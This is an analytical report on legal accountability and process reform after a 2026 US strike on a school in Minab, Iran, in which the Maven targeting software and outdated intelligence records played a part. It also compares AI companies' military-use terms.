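The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included reprimands and removal from command, and nobody stood trial. According to Kumar, the military accepted that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It said this was not a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

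Under a recklessness test, investigators would have had to ask what the crew thought when the targeting system's output conflicted with their own judgment, and whether anyone at headquarters suspected a mistake. They might still have found that nobody was aware of a substantial risk. But if only intent counts, the criminal inquiry ends once investigators accept that the crew made a mistake. An intent-only test would also rule out war crimes charges for Minab on the facts now public. Kumar says that American inquiries into other strikes, from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz in Syria in 2019, also examined the rules of engagement without investigating possible war crimes.

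### What the state owes

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, a warring party is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. An intelligence agency's conduct is also attributable to the state. Victims therefore don't have to show whether the analyst, the database staff or the commander was at fault, since they all acted for the same state.

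The law is less settled on whether an honest mistake breaches the duty of distinction. Orenstein treats the duty as objective, so hitting a school violates it whatever the attacker believed. He notes, however, that the United States considers a good-faith belief sufficient, provided it is reasonable. Failing to take feasible precautions is a separate breach. Human Rights Watch relied on the duty to take precautions when it said that the findings on Minab "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

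A state that has committed such a breach owes full reparation. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* lists restitution, rehabilitation and compensation. For Minab, this could mean rebuilding the school, paying for years of medical and psychological care, and compensating the families. Under international law, the state should also acknowledge the breach and, where necessary, guarantee that it won't happen again.

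The United States usually makes ex gratia payments instead, which means that it pays without admitting a legal obligation. The amounts vary enormously:

| Strike | American payment | Same rate for the 157 identified dead in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | About $6,000 per death | About $0.9 million |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, in a 1996 settlement | About $39 million, before inflation |

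The families of the passengers did better largely because Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the payment was part of the settlement. Iran probably can't do the same for Minab, because in 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from the 1955 friendship treaty on which Iran had partly relied for the court's jurisdiction. The Minab families can't easily sue in American courts either. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the government, but it excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from injuries in a foreign country. Compensation would therefore probably depend on negotiations between the two governments or on a decision by Congress.

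States also have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations and, where appropriate, to prosecute. In Kumar's view, the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab, a fact-finding investigation under Army Regulation 15-6, can't fulfil these duties by itself. It could be the basis for criminal charges, but only if someone outside the chain of command is willing to read it for that purpose.

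### Suing the supplier

Families could also try to sue the company that made the software. The best-known obstacle is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine co-pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

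Targeting software fits this test less neatly than a helicopter hatch, because a company may sell much the same product to commercial customers and revise it every few weeks. Appeals courts have held that the government must have reviewed the design, not merely rubber-stamped it. If officials accepted an update without examining it, they arguably never approved its specifications. A supplier might also lose the defence if it knew that its program gave no warning about old records and that officers believed it did, but failed to tell the Pentagon.

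The larger obstacle is the combatant-activities exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act. It mentions only claims against the government, but courts have extended its protection to contractors. A suit over Minab would look very similar to *Koohi v. United States* (1992), which arose after the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655. Relatives of the passengers sued both the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, on the ground that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people at whom the military directs force in wartime. The court applied this rule even though the passengers were civilians and Congress had not declared war.

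The most promising way to overcome the exception is to show that the company disobeyed the military. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, an American soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at Bagram airbase sued the contractor that employed the bomber. He argued that the exception should not protect a company that had violated its contract and the military's instructions. The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025, and older appeals court decisions on contractors have to be read with that case in mind. For a software supplier, the equivalent violation might be skipping a test that the contract required or switching a model without permission.

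Foreign victims have occasionally won lawsuits by alleging an international crime. In November 2024 a Virginia jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis who had sued the contractor CACI, which appealed. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, an 18th-century law that the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed. CACI's interrogators had allegedly conspired with soldiers in the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison. It would be much harder to show that a software company knowingly took part in an attack on a school.

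Plaintiffs also face limits on the evidence they can use. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep logs and contracts out of court. Palantir decided to add a check for inconsistent intelligence after the Minab strike, but federal rules of evidence don't let the families use a later improvement to prove that the original design was defective. They could use it to show that such a check was feasible, if the company disputed that.

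The Pentagon has better options than the families. It can enforce the contract, withhold payment, or sue under the False Claims Act if a supplier lied about what it had tested. An insider can also bring such a suit on the government's behalf. Most of any money recovered would go to the government, but the case might reveal what the company had told the Pentagon.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. They gradually lose that control if the machine changes its own rules as it learns, so the usual reason for blaming them disappears.

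In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that no one can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by weapons that make their own choices. If the programmers disclosed the weapon's limits, it seems unfair to blame them for choices it later makes by itself. It also seems unfair to blame a commander who can't control those choices. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but are not fully responsible for what they do. He thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

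The usual reply is that a person always chose to deploy the system. An officer who releases a dangerous dog into a crowd can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bites. Similarly, a commander who uses software without knowing how often it fails takes a risk with other people's lives. The reply is convincing when somebody deployed the system carelessly. It's weaker when the developers tested the system properly, the commander respected its limits and the system still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, because blaming the commander then amounts to blaming someone for bad luck.

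Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that Sparrow had asked the wrong question, and that it matters more whether a weapon distributes the risk of death fairly. They also argued that governments have a duty to regulate the weapon's design and manufacture. This seems partly right, because people already accept that some deaths from well-tested medicines are nobody's fault. But the people who take a medicine usually benefit from it, whereas children in a school next to a naval base don't benefit from the enemy's faster targeting.

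State responsibility closes part of the gap, because the state can owe reparation even if its software was unpredictable, but it doesn't settle which individuals are to blame. With decision-support software, the main cause of the gap is probably that dozens of people each contribute a little and none of them knows enough to stop the strike, rather than that a machine rewrites its own rules. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it existed long before AI. Software can make it worse by involving contractors, data suppliers and model developers, and by removing conversations in which two people might have combined what they knew.

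### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

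A civilian case shows how the law can assign responsibility when a machine under human supervision kills someone. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators faulted the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and its failure to guard against drivers' inattention. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do poorly.

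A human-in-the-loop rule ensures that an investigator can identify the commander who approved a strike, but not that the commander could have prevented it. In October 2026 the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right, but if that person saw only a military label and a set of coordinates, most of the responsibility lies with others.

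Holding people responsible regardless of fault improves safety only when they have the power to change the conditions they work under. Navies hold a captain responsible for a collision even if he or she was asleep at the time, which gives captains a strong reason to train their crews well. Captains control the training and the watch schedule, and can slow the ship down. There is a similar case for blaming the officer who approves a target, but an approver on a night shift may control neither the number of files nor the age of the data.

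The earlier test of giving the same file to other officers also helps show whether the approver deserves the blame. If hardly any of them approve the strike, the approver probably ignored something important, and a human-in-the-loop rule makes the right person responsible. If most of them approve it too, investigators should turn to whoever decided what the file contained and how long reviewers had. In that case the rule mostly puts the blame on the wrong person, unless it also makes a senior officer answerable for the design of the review.

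### The legal dispute over Minab

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, made up of three independent experts, published its report on 17 September 2026 after interviewing 73 people and examining satellite images, videos and munitions. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the school building was the "intended point of impact". Two missiles hit the building. The second struck the upper floor, where children had gone after the first. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found no evidence of military use.

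Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces the report's legal conclusion, paragraph 126, in which the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission also noted that the United States had not answered the mission's requests for information or fully disclosed its own investigation.

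The mission went beyond negligence and said that the United States had acted recklessly, directing the strikes at the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. A contributor to Opinio Juris also considers the analysis unconvincing, but has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

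The choice of crime is one difficulty. An indiscriminate attack is typically one that is not directed at a specific military objective, such as rockets fired at a whole town. Missiles that hit the exact building their planners had chosen don't obviously fit. The mission could perhaps argue that an attacker who doesn't verify a target has not really directed the attack at a military objective, but that would make every serious failure of verification an indiscriminate attack. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so the finding depends on customary law. EconoTimes reports that the mission named another crime, making a civilian object the object of an attack, but this does not match paragraph 126.

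It is also unclear whose awareness the mission meant. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to be a school, but may not have known that it was on a target list. Senior officers reportedly knew that the list relied on old intelligence, but perhaps not that it included a school. Their combined knowledge gives the state all the necessary information, which is enough for state responsibility. But a person can be convicted only if he or she personally had the guilty state of mind.

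The lawyers who have analysed the strike differ mainly on what a gross failure to check can prove. Orenstein argued in March that if nobody in the chain knew about the school, an error from an old database entry "falls well short" of the intent the Rome Statute requires. Marta Bo, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but thinks it can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failures so apparent and their result so foreseeable that it would be difficult to argue that the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk.

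Bo's inference seems too quick when applied to individuals. The painted walls and the playground show that anyone who looked would have recognised a school, but an officer who never looked may have been unaware of the risk. The reports of July 2026 matter more here than the walls, because officers who were warned that the intelligence was years old, and bypassed the warning for speed, had a reason to look. Orenstein had already made an exception for commanders who were specifically warned of the misclassification. A general warning about the list doesn't meet that exception, but it would support a case for recklessness.

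In April, more than 100 American experts in international law took a position between the two, saying that the strike likely violated the law of war and could be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible had been reckless. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) similarly treat the violation separately in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and leave American accountability to a second article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Separating these questions avoids the common mistake in public debate of assuming that a strike was lawful because nobody intended to hit a school.

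Who is responsible for the strike could depend on the part Maven played in it. Bo assumes that systems of this type can flag old data, so that failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty of precaution. If Maven had such a function in February and staff had turned it off, the fault would lie with the military. If it had none and Palantir had led users to think it did, the company would share the blame, even if its legal defences succeeded in court. Orenstein suggests that the software may have "laundered" the old classification by making it seem better supported by analysis than it was. That could explain why officers didn't doubt the file. If so, they are less likely to have been reckless, and investigators would have more reason to examine the people who told them to trust the system.

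On the public evidence, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Who | What they reportedly knew | What a case against them would need |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst of 2019 | The site seemed to have become a school | Proof of a duty to alert the target staff, and a failure to do so |
| Those responsible for the database entry | Unknown | For dereliction, a uniformed person whose job it was to update the entry |
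| Senior officers who received the warnings | The intelligence behind the list was years old | For a war crime, proof that they understood the risk and accepted it |
| The commander who approved the building | Unknown, perhaps only the old description | Proof of a skipped check or a doubt that the commander suppressed |
| The United States | Not decisive | Proof of an unreasonable mistake or a failure to take feasible precautions |
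| Palantir | Unknown | Proof of a concealed danger or a breach of contract, and a way past the combatant-activities exception |

The state case against the United States is by far the strongest, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew or intended. Among individuals, the officers who received the warnings face the greatest legal risk. Their cases would depend on how the warnings were worded, who opened them, and whether anyone proposed a recheck and was refused. The Pentagon can answer these questions from its own records and the interviews that Central Command has restricted access to.

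## Changing the process so that the error is not repeated

To avoid hitting another misidentified building, a military has to change how its staff keep, question and approve target records. A court-martial or a payment to the families would leave the old records in place. Most safeguards catch one kind of error and miss others, and there is very little public evidence on how well any of them works.

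### Expiry dates on target records

An expiry date makes a record unusable after a set time unless an analyst confirms it again, so that buildings whose use has changed are caught. If 1% of the buildings on a list change use each year and every record is eight years old, about 77 in 1,000 records will be wrong. With a two-year expiry date and an average record age of one year, about 10 in 1,000 will be wrong.

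The main requirement is analysts' time. With 10,000 records and a two-year limit, analysts would have to renew 5,000 a year. At three hours each, that is full-time work for about nine people. Recruiting them may be harder than funding their posts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. According to The Decoder's summary of his remarks, by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

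An expiry rule for target records fails if it counts from the wrong date. Reviewers reportedly looked at the Minab site several times after 2019, so the record would have stayed current under a rule that counted from the last review. It would be safer to count from the newest evidence of how the building is used, such as a dated image that the analyst has to attach. The software should also reject expired records automatically, because the DIA reportedly already had a revalidation rule and managers let it lapse.

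### Links between intelligence tools and the target database

Linking the tools catches cases in which one analyst knows about a change and the target staff don't. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database, according to The Decoder, and in 2020 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported long-standing deficiencies in that database. Its replacement is years late, so an easier first step might be a search across all the tools for every remark about a set of coordinates.

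A link shouldn't let a remark change the record automatically. Analysts make mistakes, and an enemy could protect a barracks by listing it as a school on a public map. It would be better for each new remark to put the target on hold until somebody resolves the remark, although this will delay some lawful strikes unnecessarily.

Even a remark that reaches the right person may be too vague to act on. The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the words analysts and operators use to express how certain they are. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff's work on this might not meet the plan's intent. On 17 February 2026, eleven days before the Minab strike, the Inspector General also issued a classified advisory urging the Pentagon to standardise its targeting terms.

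### Blocks that need a named officer's reason

CNN reported that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the war with Iran. A block is harder to ignore than a warning because it would keep a target with an expired record or an unresolved remark off the strike list until a named officer wrote down why the strike should go ahead anyway.

The block takes up senior officers' time, partly by design. If an honest override takes ten minutes, 30 a day take five hours and 900 take 150 hours. A headquarters that needs 900 overrides on the first day of a war probably isn't ready to strike those targets.

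This would most obviously fail if an officer pasted "operational necessity" into 900 boxes. The software could refuse group overrides, and somebody outside the command could receive a daily count of overrides. A signed reason would also be evidence of what the officer knew, which matters in any later case for recklessness. That gives the officer a strong incentive to order a new satellite image instead of overriding, but also an incentive to discourage staff from recording doubts. Junior analysts therefore need to be able to place a hold without their commander's permission.

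### The civilian-harm plan of 2022

The largest American attempt at an independent check was the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which followed years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered it in January 2022, five months after the Kabul strike. The Pentagon released it that August, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The GAO found that the plan covered 61 of the 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies.

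One of the plan's main methods was the red team, a group outside the planning staff that argues against the staff's conclusions. The plan intended red teams to help prevent misidentification of targets, much as the Air Force's inspector general had recommended after the Kabul strike. The Army reopened its school for red teams in 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. Regional commands hired specialists to study civilian life around possible targets, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff and collected lessons from past strikes. The Army was also building a database of civilian-harm reports, due in October 2025.

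The civilian-protection program cost around $80 million and employed a little under 200 people, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation published by Defense One. A red team is well suited to catching errors like those in Kabul and Minab, in which everyone shares the same false belief about a target. But the program's specialists could only advise. Wes Bryant, formerly the center's chief of civilian harm assessments, told the Daily Herald that the program had no part in decisions on planned strikes and did no legal review.

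The plan had problems before the Trump administration took office. The Inspector General found that until December 2024, the plan's steering committee hadn't said which offices were responsible for each action. Fourteen parts of the Pentagon had difficulty hiring and training qualified people. Still, by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four.

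### How the Pentagon dismantled it

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the program. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut, the smallest of the three. Two others rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. Central Command wanted to keep its full staff of 16 and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification" if it lost them.

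Hegseth overrode them. By the start of the Iran war, the whole program had been cut by almost 90%, to about two dozen people, some of them part-time. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Luján (2026), the cut at the combatant commands was more than 90%, and the Pentagon removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the center went from 40 people to nine.

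Central Command's own team fell from ten people to one, according to its commander, Admiral Cooper. The memo's figure of 16 may include all authorised posts, and Cooper's figure of ten only those that were filled. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center, but the law was still in force a year later.

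The Pentagon has given several reasons. According to current and former officials, Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". He later told generals and admirals that he wanted no more "overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's civilian leadership called the program redundant. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the Inspector General that the policy has to reflect the current leadership's priorities, and that the Pentagon was obeying the law because the center still had full-time staff. When senators asked Hegseth about the cuts in April 2026, he replied that no military works harder to protect civilians, according to a post on longform.social that quotes him.

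Critics think the cuts were dangerous and illegal. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to the Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Inspector General wrote more cautiously that the Pentagon "may not comply" with the civilian-casualty policy that Congress requires. Crow and Warren (2026), writing to Hegseth with other Democratic lawmakers, asked whether Central Command had finished its own civilian-harm regulation, which was still a draft in February 2025, before it attacked Iran.

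The program was partly redundant, because lawyers, analysts and commanders already have a duty to verify targets. But they mostly work from the same file, and none of them has the specific job of assuming that it is wrong. The program added a method they lacked. Saving $80 million does not seem to justify removing that method, even if it prevented only an occasional strike like the one on the school.

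It is less certain that this would have prevented that strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources listed staffing cuts among the contributing causes. A specialist on the target team who opened a recent image would have seen the playground. But commanders who bypassed one warning might have bypassed another, and a defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center.

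Nobody can settle this with data. In March 2024 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measures for the plan, and the Pentagon refused. The 2025 campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, by the Pentagon's count, while the program was shrinking, but most of those deaths came from two strikes, too few to show a trend.

In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its old size, which is essentially the option nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. *A Tragedy in Iran Might Persuade Hegseth to Change Course* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a July report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon might restore up to half of the posts it had cut. At the end of August, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman and Fadel, 2026) still described a partial restoration as a possibility. *US absent as western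 powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the group that met.

The Colby proposal would move the center from the Army to the Joint Staff, closer to the Navy and Air Force, which carry out most current strikes. That should help the center be heard. It would help more if a red team could place a hold that only a named officer could lift.

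### What changed in Maven after Minab

Since the strike, Palantir has made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's September report on the changes. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more open-source intelligence (publicly available information, such as websites and maps) and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

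These changes address the right error, because a search of open sources should find a school that has its own website and a Google Maps listing. But the report doesn't give figures for how many wrong targets the new checks have caught, and some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will cause deadly mistakes.

Maven also still can't correct the authoritative database, with good reason. Software that could rewrite the record might introduce its own errors, or remove a real target after an enemy planted false information. But a flag in Maven warns only the people who see it. If an analyst drops a target after a flag but nobody corrects the database, the same building can return on next month's list or in another command's plans. Each confirmed flag should therefore open a correction request with an owner and a deadline, and the target should stay on hold until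 the owner closes the request.

### AI as a checker

An analyst with 15 minutes may compare two satellite images. In that time, software could go through years of intelligence reports, local websites in Persian and every available image of the site. It can do this for every target on the list, including those nobody doubts. It could also be limited to looking for reasons to disqualify a target, so that it gives the reviewer something to investigate instead of another reason to approve.

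The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence built a prototype assistant by adding its data on civilian surroundings to AskSage, an AI platform that the Army uses. The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. That could make a check possible where there had been none. This is the only measured result so far, and it doesn't show whether the assessments were right.

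Older accuracy figures are a reason for caution. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Vision models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the current system, but they show that the Pentagon can measure accuracy.

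A checker can fail by reading the same outdated record as everyone else, or by making reviewers less careful. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and that careful reviewers working alone catch 70% of them. Once software flags a wrong target, reviewers reject it 90% of the time. A checker with independent sources flags 16 of the 20, while one that relies mainly on the old records flags eight:

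| Hypothetical arrangement | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, no checker | 6 |
| Independent checker, reviewers still examine the rest carefully | About 3 |
| Independent checker, reviewers approve everything without a flag | About 6 |
| Checker with old records, reviewers approve everything without a flag | About 13 |

In the third row, the reviewers' reliance on the software cancels nearly all of its benefit. In the last row, the software does more harm than good. Before Minab, some of Central Command's staff reportedly relied on Maven to find stale records. Now that Maven does flag inconsistencies, staff are probably more tempted to trust an unflagged file, because that trust will usually be justified.

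The checker's other drawback is false alarms. If it also flags 10% of the 980 correct targets, reviewers will have 114 flags to resolve, only 16 of them for real errors. At three hours each, the flags will take 342 hours to resolve, compared with 3,000 hours to check the whole list thoroughly. The difference is so large that commanders will want to skip the unflagged targets.

On balance, a checker seems well worth having, provided it can only add doubts. Its screen should list the sources it searched and their dates, and never show a green light. A headquarters should test the checker and its reviewers together on planted files before relying on it, because testing the software alone would not show the difference between the second and third rows.

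### Damage assessment after every strike

In the standard assessment, analysts first check whether the weapon hit the intended target. By that measure, the Minab strike was a success. To detect a wrongful strike, analysts also have to check whether the target was correctly identified in the file, using evidence the planners didn't have, such as local news, videos and reports from outside groups.

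The US military currently has little capacity to learn from wrongful strikes. In May, Cooper said there was no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. When Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, it found that Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had no way to receive such reports. Because the civilian-harm database was cancelled, it is also hard to notice when several strikes have gone wrong for the same reason.

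Assessing every strike thoroughly would be expensive, but a random sample would show how common the problem is. Suppose analysts examined 650 of 13,000 strikes in depth and found that 13 had hit the wrong kind of site. That would suggest about 260 such strikes in the whole campaign, with a plausible range of roughly 150 to 440. Analysts would still check the remaining strikes briefly, and assess one fully whenever somebody reported civilian harm.

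Assessments can fail because the evidence is under rubble in enemy territory, or because nobody wants the answer. The Pentagon's rules on public casualty figures may add to the second problem. *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), a June memorandum issued under the Pentagon's new secondary name, the Department of War, bars officials from citing figures from designated terrorist organisations as authoritative, and from estimating when they have no credible information from another source. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because armed groups do inflate death tolls, but it also lets a command that makes no assessment of its own truthfully decline to give any number.

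### A mandatory pause after grave civilian harm

Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" in the Foreign Policy In Focus essay on Maven's role in Iran. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system would be suspended in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approvals would begin, and the military would have to explain the system's role publicly. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed limit.

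The military already does something similar with aircraft. After a V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight airmen, the US military grounded the entire fleet for about three months. It accepted the loss of capability because other Ospreys might have had the same fault. An outdated database poses the same kind of risk, but to foreign civilians.

A pause could prevent a second strike with the same cause. Within a week of the Minab strike, the Pentagon's assessments indicated that the United States was responsible, and thousands of the campaign's strikes were still to come.

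How much a suspension disrupts operations depends on what is suspended. Maven supported nearly all the strikes in Iran, so suspending it everywhere would have either halted the campaign or sent staff back to spreadsheets, which have errors of their own. It would also have done little about the database behind the Minab strike, because planners could have kept using the same records by hand. It would be better to pause strikes on the category of targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, that would have meant pausing strikes on fixed sites without recent evidence of how they were being used, while continuing strikes on missile launchers that crews could see on video.

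An enemy could try to trigger a pause with faked evidence or by placing civilians near a target. A high threshold and a quick first review would limit this. Keeping the pause narrow would also help, because the enemy would gain less from triggering it. A command could also avoid a pause by never finding reports of harm credible, so someone outside the chain of command, with access to the strike records, has to make that judgment.

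The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon's AI policy to also cover software that supports or shapes the development of targets and recommendations to attack them. That could close much of the gap that leaves Maven outside the directive on autonomous weapons. But Hudson points out that the bill doesn't require an automatic pause or guarantee the public an explanation.

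## What AI companies forbid and permit in military contracts

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can limit its use in targeting through their terms of sale. A public usage policy sets rules for ordinary customers, a government contract can loosen those rules, and the company can train the model to refuse certain requests. The public policy often does not reflect what the Pentagon may do. In January 2026, Anthropic's military terms had fewer restrictions than its commercial ones, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's suit against the Pentagon. The military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

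### From broad bans to lawful use

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven. The principles listed things the company would not build, including weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security.

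Google's 2018 pledge was weaker on targeting than it sounded. Google could arguably have supplied a language model to summarise reports for target files without breaking it, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of such a model.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, which would have covered a summary of a target file as well as a drone. The company then deleted those words but kept a narrower ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said the change would allow national security work such as cyber defence. By the end of 2024 it had agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

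Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, bans military use, but in November 2024 the company exempted American agencies and their contractors. Anthropic also relaxed its limits, though its first exceptions for government customers, made in 2024, kept its bans on malicious cyber operations and on designing or using weapons. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Musk's company xAI now supplies the Pentagon with Grok, but that doesn't by itself break the pledge, which concerned weapons that kill without a human decision.

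### The terms in 2026

In February 2026, xAI agreed that the Pentagon could use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced an agreement at the end of the month and published part of the text. Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The models also may not make other high-stakes decisions that those rules reserve for people.

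This clause adds little to the existing rules, since neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve every strike. But OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon couldn't weaken the clause by rewriting the directive. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that this keeps them out of weapons that have to work without a connection. That may be a useful limit for drones, but it makes no difference to targeting software that runs at a headquarters.

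Google's classified agreement followed in April and, according to The Information, allows any lawful government purpose. Under its reported terms, the AI is not intended for autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight and control, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. In May the Pentagon announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several others would provide AI on classified networks for lawful operational use.

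Microsoft's general code of conduct for AI services requires appropriate human oversight of decisions that could injure someone, though a Pentagon contract may set different terms. Palantir's position is different because its products include target selection. It says publicly that customers are responsible for decisions and data quality.

The table compares these terms as they last became public:

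| Supplier | Fully autonomous weapons | Suggesting targets to a person | What the approver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pentagon terms until the 2026 dispute | Forbidden | Allowed | Not specified |
| OpenAI, February 2026 contract | Forbidden where existing rules require human control | Allowed | Whatever existing rules require |
| Google, April 2026 agreement | Not intended without appropriate oversight | Allowed with appropriate oversight | "Appropriate" is not defined |
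| SpaceX (Grok) | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Not specified |
| Microsoft, general code | Human oversight required | Allowed with human oversight | "Appropriate" is not defined |
| Meta, Llama licence | US military exempt from the ban on military use | Same exemption | Not specified |
| Palantir | No public ban | A core function of Maven | Left to the customer |

The AI companies' terms differ considerably on autonomous weapons but hardly at all on decision support. None specifies how much time an approver needs, what evidence they must see, or how reliably they must catch wrong targets.

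### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's restrictions at first. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms for Claude already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

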